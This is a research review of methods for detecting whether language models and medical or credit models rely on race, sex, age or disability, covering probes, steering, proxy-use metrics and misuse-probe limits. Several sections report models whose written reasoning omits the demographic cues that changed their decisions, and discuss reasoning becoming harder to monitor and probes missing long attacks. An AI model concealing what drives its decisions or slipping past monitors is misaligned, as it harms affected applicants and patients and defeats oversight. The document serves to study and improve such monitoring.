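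### What the models wrote about their decisions

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for race and gender and found nothing. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, because its developer had trained it to reason before answering and earlier work suggested that such models might give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. It favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, but its reasoning did not mention demographics on any of the 63 résumés where the demographic signal changed its answer. For example, it invited Tamika Williams, saying that her roughly 20 years of experience outweighed the poor format of her résumé. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing its outdated format and his mostly military background, reasons that would not look suspicious on their own.

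*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models and an automated search. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes versions of each application with and without them. A statistical test then identifies the attributes that shift decisions. The search counts an attribute as unmentioned if the tested model's reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On the résumé data from Karvonen and Marks, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for Black candidates. The effects were about 3 to 5 points.

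However, the models mentioned demographic attributes more often than in the earlier study. In one version of the race test, six of the seven models cited race so often that the search excluded the result. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and wrote of one applicant that she was "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Yet Grok often noted such details without using them as reasons, and on loan applications it sometimes called them irrelevant. A monitor that searched the reasoning for demographic terms would therefore miss many decisions that relied on race and flag others in which the model had only mentioned it.

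Training a model to reason may not help much. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model without that training on loan applications. Their filter for mentioned attributes removed almost the same share of candidate attributes for both, 97.0% and 97.2%, though this was only one pair of models. The newest general evidence is consistent with this result. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. Better base models solved more problems without writing anything down, and some later training made models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Wang, Low and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor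 through their written reasoning.

Language models can arguably already screen résumés without written reasoning. In the Meta tests, the largest gaps between Black and White candidates came from models that answered only "Yes" or "No". Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on tasks too hard to do without it, but judging one résumé is not such a task.

### Looking for reliance before it shows

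Karvonen and Marks came closer to a warning system in an exploratory appendix. They applied attribution patching to sparse-autoencoder features about a quarter of the way through the model. This method uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the difference between "Yes" and "No". Models in which race or gender features ranked high on a simple prompt tended to have larger gaps between groups when later given realistic prompts. They warn that this pattern may be due to chance, because they had few models and many ways of running the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. Sparse autoencoders may also miss features that affect decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a credit task in which steering showed that race affected decisions, but the autoencoders found no race features.

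In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) asked whether race and gender change how competent a model takes a candidate to be. They built an "expertise" direction from the average activations for sentences claiming years of study, minus the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They applied it to three small open models in a modified version of the Karvonen and Marks hiring task. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it away lowered the rate to 24.8%.

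The candidates' positions along this direction differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs underestimate bias. Cyberey and colleagues conclude something similar from steering audits of other kinds of decisions. A more cautious explanation is that the internal differences were too small to change many answers, or that something else in the model offset them. With 111 résumés, a gap of one or two percentage points in hiring rates would also be hard to detect. Comparing the models' margins for "Yes", as well as their final answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

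Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet the candidates it normally rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. This is a further reason for caution, because steering strongly along a direction can change a model's decisions even when the direction does little to explain the decisions it normally makes. Fuentes and Mueller leave it to future work to use such signals to detect bias in advance.

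### Age, disability and combinations of attributes

Studies of newer models and other attributes have mostly compared the models' choices without looking inside the models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) had each model choose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. It compared 9 base models, trained only to predict text, with 20 models trained further to follow instructions. Both kinds favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The estimated effect of being female was 0.025 in the base models and 0.136 in the further-trained models, and that of being disabled was −0.035 and −0.072 respectively.

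The word "amplifies" needs some qualification, because the effect of education also grew, from 0.021 to 0.133. The trained models responded more strongly to most of what they read, and the penalty for disability shrank relative to the effect of education. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes something similar for age in Olmo, a family of models whose developer publishes versions from successive stages of training. The stage that trained the model on example answers increased age bias, but it also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications.

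The direction of bias also varies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still listed languages and hobbies. The models inferred ethnicity from the languages and gender from the hobbies, and favoured Chinese and White men over Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and made it worse in some of them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which concerns Japan, reviews conflicting earlier results on gender. It suggests that how the task is framed and gendered wording in job descriptions may affect which sex a model favours.

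Age, disability and ethnicity would be harder to monitor than the two attributes that Karvonen and Marks studied. Age does not divide naturally into two groups, and on a résumé it is closely related to years of experience, which an employer may legitimately value. Disability covers conditions that a model may represent in different ways. Four ethnic groups have no single midpoint on one line, so the monitor would need a space of several directions, an extension that Karvonen and Marks propose.

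Testing one attribute at a time can also understate bias against a combination of attributes. If a model penalises Malay women but neither Malay men nor other women, averaging over all women or all Malay applicants would dilute the effect. *ABLEIST* (2025) examines combinations that include disability, in hiring scenarios that language models generate, and sorts the harms into types such as infantilisation and tokenism. A single score for "Yes" or "No" would not show that a favourable recommendation was patronising.

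### From removing a signal to flagging a decision

Karvonen and Marks apply their edit to every application, so it does not show whether race or gender would have affected the decision on a particular applicant. Their evidence that the edit works is a smaller gap between groups, which does little to show whether the right individual decisions changed.

Their set-up could provide the missing test. For each open model and résumé, a researcher would record whether changing the name changed the answer, and whether neutralising the activations did. Comparing the two results would give the true-positive and false-positive rates of a simple monitor. The 63 résumés cannot be used because they came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model that Karvonen and Marks could not edit. Gemma-3 27B is a better candidate because Arcuschin and colleagues found that it favoured women by 5 points and that its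 responses seldom mentioned this, and Karvonen and Marks had already shown that editing could reduce its gaps.

The test would also have to allow for chance. The 63 résumés make up more than half of the set, a much larger share than the net gap of 10 to 11 points. Some of the changes probably went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Others may have occurred because the candidate was borderline and any change to the text could have changed the answer. Swapping one White man's name for another's would show how often that kind of change occurs.

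A monitor that passed would have been shown to work only on a narrow task. The candidates all applied for IT jobs, and most prompts contained a long description of the company but little about the job. An employer's own system would compare each résumé with specific requirements, and might also rank the applicants or score their interviews.

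## What has been found inside medical and credit models?

Researchers have found representations of race and sex inside medical models and have shifted the models' answers by changing those representations. Evidence that models rely on these attributes in realistic clinical decisions is weaker. All the results below come from experiments or audits, not from monitors running on live decisions.

### Race and sex in models that read clinical notes

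Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for individual neurons linked to race in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that, when active, pushes the activations in one fixed direction. The test sentences came from real hospital notes. Some stated the patient's race ("Pt is 42 yo AA female"), while others only hinted at it ("Pt required a Spanish interpreter").

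Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on the direct and indirect mentions, then searched the last four layers for neurons that push the model's activations in the probes' directions. They interpreted each neuron by the words it makes more likely, which included "Asian" and "African" for neurons found through direct mentions, and "Moscow", "Vietnam" and "Caribbean" for those found through indirect mentions. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, so a monitor built from texts that state race could miss a model's response to a patient's language or birthplace.

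The models then had to identify a patient's race from an indirect mention. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made only 36 errors, but in 27 of them it also labelled a White patient as Asian, while Mistral most often mislabelled White patients as Black. Hu and colleagues reversed the neurons linked to each model's usual wrong answer and multiplied their strength by five. Reversing the "direct" neurons eliminated that wrong answer in all three models and corrected between 75% and 100% of the misclassified sentences. Reversing the "indirect" neurons left some of the errors.

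This success follows partly from how the experimenters chose the "direct" neurons. They picked neurons that promote words like "Asian", and "Asian" was one of the permitted answers, so reversing those neurons would make that answer less likely whatever the question. In addition, the task asked for the patient's race, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

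Their measurements of neuron activity are more directly relevant to monitoring. In Qwen, the average activity of the "direct" neurons for Asian patients was 5.85 on White patients the model mislabelled as Asian and 6.04 on White patients it labelled correctly. An alarm triggered by that activity could not have distinguished the errors from the correct answers.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied a task closer to a clinical decision. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When OLMo-7B wrote invented cases of multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were female. Copying the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one middle layer, at double strength or more, made every patient male. Activations copied from a prompt about prostate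 cancer had the same effect, and also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. A monitor that tracks a sex direction will therefore detect sex from diagnoses alone. Information about race was more spread out, and patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better than patching one.

Ahsan and colleagues next removed the gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered "Yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with "Female" patched in than with "Male", and 8.3 points more often with "Black" than with "White". Both figures varied widely across four wordings of the question. When the researchers wrote the attribute into the text instead, the sex gap was almost the same (3.6 points), but the race gap was only 4.3 points. Patching may have exaggerated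 the model's ordinary reliance on race, since it inserted the representation at twice its natural strength.

### Race features that carry little of the effect

Munigety studied GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features. Almost all of these features are zero for any given token, so a person can often work out what each one responds to.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this tool on two small Gemma-2 models reading discharge summaries. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American" and to pregnancy complications more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Feature labels based on general text were unreliable in this setting. A public catalogue listed one feature under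 vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace then asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the "Black" feature raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a "White" feature lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, yet the reasons they gave never mentioned race.

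The same features mattered far less in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace wrote either "African-American" or "white" into patients' notes and asked the models about the risk of particular conditions. They also varied the patient's race in scenarios about pain relief. Race shifted the models' margin between "Yes" and "No" in all five tests, by 0.15 to 0.51. Switching off every feature related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, made no difference in three tests. It narrowed the gap between races by 0.05 out of 0.51 in another and by 0.03 out of 0.18 in the last. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the remaining test, on cocaine abuse, it reversed the gap, so the model leaned more towards "Yes" for White patients.

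Editing the notes showed that race affected the answers, but the race features accounted for at most a sixth of the effect, so a monitor based on them would have reported almost no reliance. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that this is because race is entangled with clinical concepts in real notes. Sparse autoencoders may also be part of the problem, since they missed race in the credit task in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* too. A direction computed from pairs of notes that differ only in race, similar to the directions that Karvonen and Marks used for résumés, might capture more of the effect, and researchers could test this on the same data.

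### Can an X-ray model see race, and does it matter?

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that AI models can recognise patients' self-reported race in medical images, including chest X-rays, where doctors cannot. This raised the worry that diagnostic models were using race without anyone noticing. A later paper, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a probe on a large X-ray model with three experienced radiologists, who guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The probe recovered more of this information than the radiologists did.

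It is less clear what such a probe detects. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other hospitals. Their race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. A "race" probe might therefore respond to a mixture of those characteristics.

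In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether models use information about race when diagnosing disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), which summarises this line of work, reports that models trained to detect disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs. It concludes that the disease models learned to use race as a shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. A disease model could still exploit information about race that its general-purpose features already contained.

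Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs. Each version also predicted the patient's age, and the researchers varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged the model's representation of age. If the versions that represent age more strongly also treat age groups less equally, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

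To check the test, the researchers made two training sets, one in which age and disease were closely linked and one in which they were not. Among model versions that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by 47% per decade of life after training on the first set and by 1.6% after training on the second. The strength of the encoding was therefore almost useless for predicting its effect.

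The same test showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts was using race as a shortcut. It showed no clear sign of an age shortcut in a skin model, although the model encoded age and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links encoding to unequal performance across X-ray, eye and skin models, but the acne result shows that the two can occur together without one causing the other. Shortcut testing requires training many versions of a model, so it should be done during development. It cannot show whether the model relied on race for a particular patient.

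Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much disease classifiers used many different patient attributes, based on 230,697 X-rays from one US hospital. They removed the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how much its accuracy fell. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a patient who has the disease above one who does not.

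| Attribute | How well a probe read it (AUROC) | Fall in the disease classifier's AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probes detected sex most accurately, but removing it made the least difference. The best predictor of the size of the fall was how closely an attribute was associated with the disease among the hospital's patients.

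This result is weaker evidence against reliance than it looks, because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing each attribute, and the new classifier could make up the loss from other information. They showed that a good classifier does not need race, but the original classifier may still have used it, so a monitor has to test the model in use. They also used a linear method to remove each attribute, and a more flexible probe could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUROC of 0.91.

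Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also removed demographic information and retrained the classifiers, but they looked at errors. In one X-ray model, the rate at which classifiers wrongly declared sick patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Removing sex, race and age together cut this gap to 5.4 points. In a second model, the same removal cut the gap only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the first model, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. In the second model, a flexible probe could still identify sex almost perfectly after the removal.

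By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that removing age and two heart conditions did not narrow the gaps between age groups. The two studies used different data and models, but the choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score of every patient in one group. The group's AUROC stays the same because the ranking of patients within it doesn't change, but more healthy patients exceed the cut-off.

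In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray classifiers. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups. At a cut-off shared by all groups, however, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The highest and lowest groups typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that these differences do not show what caused them, and that differences in the patients themselves could contribute.

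A test based on AUROC alone could miss a shift in scores that changes many patients' results, so an X-ray monitor should estimate how much an attribute changes a patient's score and whether the change moves the score across the cut-off.

### When reliance is good medicine

A hiring monitor can treat almost any reliance on race or sex as a fault, but a medical monitor has to allow for conditions that are more common in one group than in another. Brown and colleagues cite breast cancer in women, melanoma in people with lighter skin and keloid scars in people with darker skin, and warn that models may perform worse if they ignore such differences. A hospital can't avoid the issue by leaving race out of the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are among the main inputs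 to triage.

In an invented example, a 27-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain in her lower abdomen. The model's margin for "see immediately" is 0.4, and its reliance score for sex is 0.7, so with sex neutralised the margin would be −0.3 and she would wait. She may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding, so the model is right to take her sex into account.

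The second patient is a Black man with a broken wrist. The model's margin for "offer strong pain relief" is −0.4 and its reliance score for race is −0.7. With race neutralised, the margin would be 0.3 and he would get the medication. His race has no bearing on whether he needs it. The same is true in Ahsan and Wallace's pain scenarios, where every patient should receive pain relief. The larger Gemma model was less likely to offer it when the patient was Black, and the smaller model was more likely to.

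The reliance scores are the same size in both cases, and in both the reliance changes the decision. The monitor cannot distinguish the cases by reading the attribute direction, so it needs medical knowledge from outside the model. Clinicians could list which attributes may count for each complaint, and whether they may raise or lower its urgency. For example, they might let female sex raise the urgency of abdominal pain but never lower it, and exclude race for fractures.

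A finer check would examine how sex affects the answer. The monitor could neutralise sex while holding the model's representation of a possible pregnancy fixed. If the score fell to nearly zero, sex affected the answer through pregnancy, which is probably legitimate. But this check would require separate representations of sex and pregnancy, and the prostate cancer result in OLMo suggests that a model's representations of sex and sex-specific conditions overlap.

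Brown and colleagues propose counting an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This criterion works only if the records used to measure performance are sound. If doctors in the past undertreated Black patients' pain, a model that used race would predict their decisions more accurately, so its use of race would not count as a shortcut.

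The hardest cases to judge are those where a disease is more common in one group than another. Ahsan and Wallace argue that when a model searches a patient's own notes for signs of a disease, the disease's prevalence among Black patients should not influence the answer. The case for using prevalence is stronger at triage, where staff know little about the patient. But relying on it puts patients at risk when their disease is rare in their group, as with men who have breast cancer. OLMo's higher estimates of depression risk for women are also ambiguous. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the model could have been using a real difference in prevalence, a stereotype or both.

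### Credit models that have no activations

White-box checking of a scorecard or tree model means reading the model's steps. A reader can see what a step such as "is the applicant's postcode on this list?" represents without training a probe. However, a step can still act as a proxy for race or sex after the lender has deleted both from the data.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define "proxy use" to capture this. A program uses a proxy if some component of it is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. They measure association as

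association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the component's result, Z is the protected attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the component's result for one applicant is replaced by its result for another applicant chosen at random. The lender sets a threshold for each measure, and the program flags components that exceed both.

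A hypothetical bank serves four postcodes with equal numbers of applicants. Everyone in two of them is White and everyone in the other two is Black. In each postcode, half the applicants are keen to borrow and half are lukewarm. The three rules below adapt examples by Datta and colleagues.

| Who gets a loan | Approval rate, White / Black | Component tested | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
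| Everyone in the White postcodes | 100% / 0% | Is the postcode a White one? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in one White and one Black postcode | 50% / 50% | Is the postcode one of these two? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keen applicants in White postcodes, lukewarm ones in Black postcodes | 50% / 50% | Is the postcode a White one? | 1 | 0.5 |

The last rule conceals discrimination by offering loans to the Black applicants least likely to accept them. Its approval rates match those of the harmless rule above it, so an audit of approval rates by race would not detect this. Inspecting the program reveals the component that sorts applicants by race. That component's influence is 0.5 because a randomly chosen applicant has a different answer to the postcode question half the time, and a different answer always reverses the decision.

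The definition measures association in both directions to avoid flagging every detailed input. In this example, an applicant's full postcode reveals their race, but knowing their race still leaves two possible postcodes, so the association is only 0.5. With enough inputs, a lender could predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way test would rule out most models.

Datta and colleagues tried their method on a public dataset of about 48,000 people, treating an income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree. The tree first tested relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". Their program then repaired the tree by replacing one of its later tests with a constant, which reduced the influence of relationship status.

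They also used records of 125 Japanese credit applicants from 1992, which came with an expert's rule for refusing unemployed, unmarried women. After they removed gender, the new tree split first on whether the applicant was unemployed. This split had only a weak association with gender (0.020), and a lender might justify it as relevant to repayment. The method leaves a person to judge whether the split is justified, much as a triage monitor would depend on clinicians.

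The main technical weakness is that the program examines one expression at a time, with some allowance for terms added together, so it could miss many expressions that each have a small influence but jointly act as a strong proxy. This is a serious gap for models that combine hundreds of trees. The lender also needs to know the protected attributes of a sample of applicants to measure association. A dishonest lender could rewrite the program to hide the proxy.

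Datta and colleagues measured influence over a whole population, but a lender could adapt their method to check single decisions. After flagging a component, the lender would change that component's result for the applicant and run the rest of the program again. A keen applicant from a Black postcode who was refused under the last rule in the table would then be approved. With a scorecard, subtraction is enough. If an applicant scores 590 against a cut-off of 600, and a flagged component lowered the score by 25 points, that component decided the outcome. This calculation is exact, unlike a reliance score based on a slope, but it measures reliance on the proxy and not on race itself.

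Activations in language models are again unlabelled, so lenders using these models would need methods such as the steering audit by Cyberey and colleagues, which covers simulated credit and medical decisions.

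## Does a probe still work when the applicants, the prompt or the model change?

A probe learns from one set of applications, one prompt and one version of a model. An employer may change all three within a year, usually for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Researchers have applied race and gender directions found with one task or prompt to others, but most evidence on long inputs and model updates comes from probes for other properties, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. None of these experiments tested a monitor for reliance on protected attributes.

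### A race subspace that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan asked Gemma 2B whether a university should admit an applicant. The prompt was a few sentences giving the applicant's name, grade average, and number of clubs and recommendation letters. A similar hiring task gave years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The names were the only indication of race, and came from lists of 100 for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White).

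Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan calculated the standard deviation of Gemma's decisions across four races for each set of qualifications, then averaged the results and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if Gemma always accepts two races and rejects the other two. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions. Each set of qualifications scores 43 or 50 when race changes the decision and 0 otherwise, so race changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of them.

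The best race subspace was at the last token of the prompt. Swaps there matched a change of name in up to 85% of cases, compared with up to 66% at the last token of the name and about 50% for guessing. Replacing every applicant's race component with the average over all races cut the bias score by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. The remaining score in admissions was 5.8, which means race still changed the decision for about one set of qualifications in eight.

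Nguyen and Tan then used the subspace from the admissions task in three new settings. As a control, they deleted 500 random dimensions instead.

| New setting | Bias score before | After averaging race | After random deletion | Acceptance rate, before → after averaging race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 66% → 70% |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 41% → 4% |
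| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | 54% → 74% |

The subspace carried over to hiring, where deleting it cut the bias score by almost two thirds and hardly changed the acceptance rate. However, random deletion achieved more than half of that reduction, so only part of it is clearly due to removing information about race.

With the bulleted list, the bias score fell because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race component worked no better than replacing all the activations at that layer with an average, which gave a score of 5.1. In the swapping test, the subspace predicted the effect of changing the applicant's race no better than a random subspace did, both with the bulleted list and when the prompt stated race.

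Nguyen and Tan call the change to a list seemingly innocuous, but the university's stated acceptance rate also changed, from 1% in the original prompt to 20% in the list version. The failure could therefore be due to the format, the stated acceptance rate or both.

Stating applicants' race also changed Gemma's decisions. The model admitted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants, whereas it favoured White applicants when it had to infer race from names. It may have used race differently when race was stated, in a way that a subspace learned from names would not be expected to capture.

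Some transfers failed in one direction but worked in the other. For example, a subspace learned from bulleted lists reduced bias on the original prompt from 10.9 to 6.4 without much change in the acceptance rate. In Llama 3.2 3B, the other model tested, no subspace transferred usefully. Applying the admissions subspace to hiring decisions made that model accept every applicant.

### Why other directions seem to transfer better

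Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures, but the directions they derived from synthetic texts still worked on real résumés. Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction also transferred to hiring decisions, although it represents competence, not a protected attribute.

Model size may explain some of the difference. Nguyen and Tan used models with two or three billion parameters, while Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion. Larger models might represent race more consistently across prompts, but nobody has run both methods on the same models to test this.

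The size of the subspace is a more concrete reason. Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 requires setting about 774,000 independent numbers, and Nguyen and Tan fitted them to 2,000 pairs of applicants. Fitting that many numbers can pick up details of one prompt, such as how Gemma weighs grades when they appear in a sentence. Karvonen and Marks used a single direction per attribute at each layer and found it by averaging, which can capture far fewer of these details.

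They also averaged over all the tokens in their texts and edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. At that point the model has combined the applicant's race with everything else it needs for its answer, and that combination may depend heavily on how the prompt asked the question.

The two papers also measure success differently. Nguyen and Tan point out that reducing bias is easier than reproducing a swap, because disturbing part of the race representation may be enough. Their hiring subspace performed close to chance at swaps in the admissions task but still lowered the bias score there from 11.9 to 8.3. Karvonen and Marks measured the gap between groups' interview rates, in which opposite changes cancel out. Gemma 2B would also have looked nearly unbiased by that measure, because its admission rates for the four groups all lay between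 57% and 63% after editing, even though race still changed one decision in eight.

A monitor has to meet the higher standard because each of its flags concerns one applicant. The successful transfers are good evidence that a model uses related directions for an attribute in different tasks, but they do not show that an employer could change the prompt and still trust individual flags.

### Applications that reveal less

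Researchers usually test demographic probes on texts that all contain a clear marker, such as "he" or "she". Real applications vary, and many will have no clear marker if the employer removes names.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor whose gender probe scores a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on sentences that differ only in the pronoun. With the same model and probe, the score falls to 0.70 on realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. It falls to 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, on a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers.

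The drop follows from what AUROC measures. Take one text by a man and one by a woman. If at least one of them contains a marker, a good probe can rank them correctly, and if neither does, it has to guess. When the groups are far apart in the activations and a share α of the texts contain a marker, the best possible score is therefore about

AUROC = 1 − ½(1 − α)²

For α = 0.3 this gives 0.755. Hai and Li's full formula also accounts for overlapping groups, which lowers the score further. The limit also applies to more flexible probes, because the missing information is not in the text.

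They also calculate how rare markers can be before a test becomes useless:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of test texts and s is the distance between the groups relative to their spread. The two z terms depend on the error rates the tester accepts, and add up to 2.49 for a 5% chance of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. If the signal is weak (s = 1), a tester needs about 290 texts when 30% contain a marker and about 2,600 when 10% do. With fewer texts, a probe that performs at chance is not evidence that the model does not encode the attribute. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a test as "underpowered" rather than as a finding of no bias.

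Natural text also causes problems in practice. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used people's conversation histories with chatbots to train linear probes for gender, ethnicity, age and other attributes on the activations of Gemma and Llama models. The probes beat simple baselines in some later layers, but their performance was low. Some groups were also very small, which makes it hard to train probes for them.

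For a hiring monitor, weak signals are a smaller problem than these scores suggest. A model that cannot infer an applicant's sex cannot rely on it, so in many of the cases where the probe does no better than chance, there is nothing to detect. The dangerous cases are those where the model infers sex from a subtle cue, such as a hobby or a college, and the probe misses it. A tester can look for these cases by checking whether the probe misses a larger share of the decisions changed by a subtle cue than of those changed by a name.

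### A name in a long file

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The work informed misuse probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic. The error rates below come from test sets and are for detecting cyber misuse, not discrimination.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

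score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

The probe missed 13.7% of short attacks (under 10,000 tokens). The researchers then placed harmful requests before, after or between large codebases, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probe missed 99.1% of these.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes a brief signal. Suppose a name takes up three tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores 0. The average is 1.0 in a 30-token sentence, 0.02 in a 1,500-token résumé, and 0.0005 in a 60,000-token hospital record. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would detect the name only in the sentence, although the name's tokens score the same in all three.

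Newer probes score a prompt by the part where the signal is strongest. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised a false alarm on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of long attacks when it was also trained only on short prompts. Training it on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

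Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more tokens that might score highly by accident. One design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. No design was best on all the tests, and the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation.

A résumé is far shorter than these prompts, but a patient's full record or a loan file with bank statements could be long enough for dilution to matter. The hiring transfer results provide little reassurance about long inputs, because Karvonen and Marks excluded the nine résumés longer than 12,000 characters to save memory.

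The newer designs would need changes to suit a demographic monitor. A probe that looks for the strongest sign of "female" would react to a male patient's record that mentions his mother's breast cancer, or to a man's résumé that names a woman as a referee. Reading the last token avoids dilution and some of these false matches, because the model has already gathered the information it needs for its answer at that token. But Nguyen and Tan found that the information gathered there can depend on the prompt.

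Another option, which nobody has tested, is to calculate the reliance score at each token and add up the results. The slope gives little weight to a token that has no effect on the decision, so a referee's name would count only if it influenced the model. But small errors would also add up over thousands of tokens.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a low threshold, flags those above a high one, and sends the rest to the language model to classify. In one version, about 8% of prompts went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The uncertainty in the error rates was large, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the cost saving.

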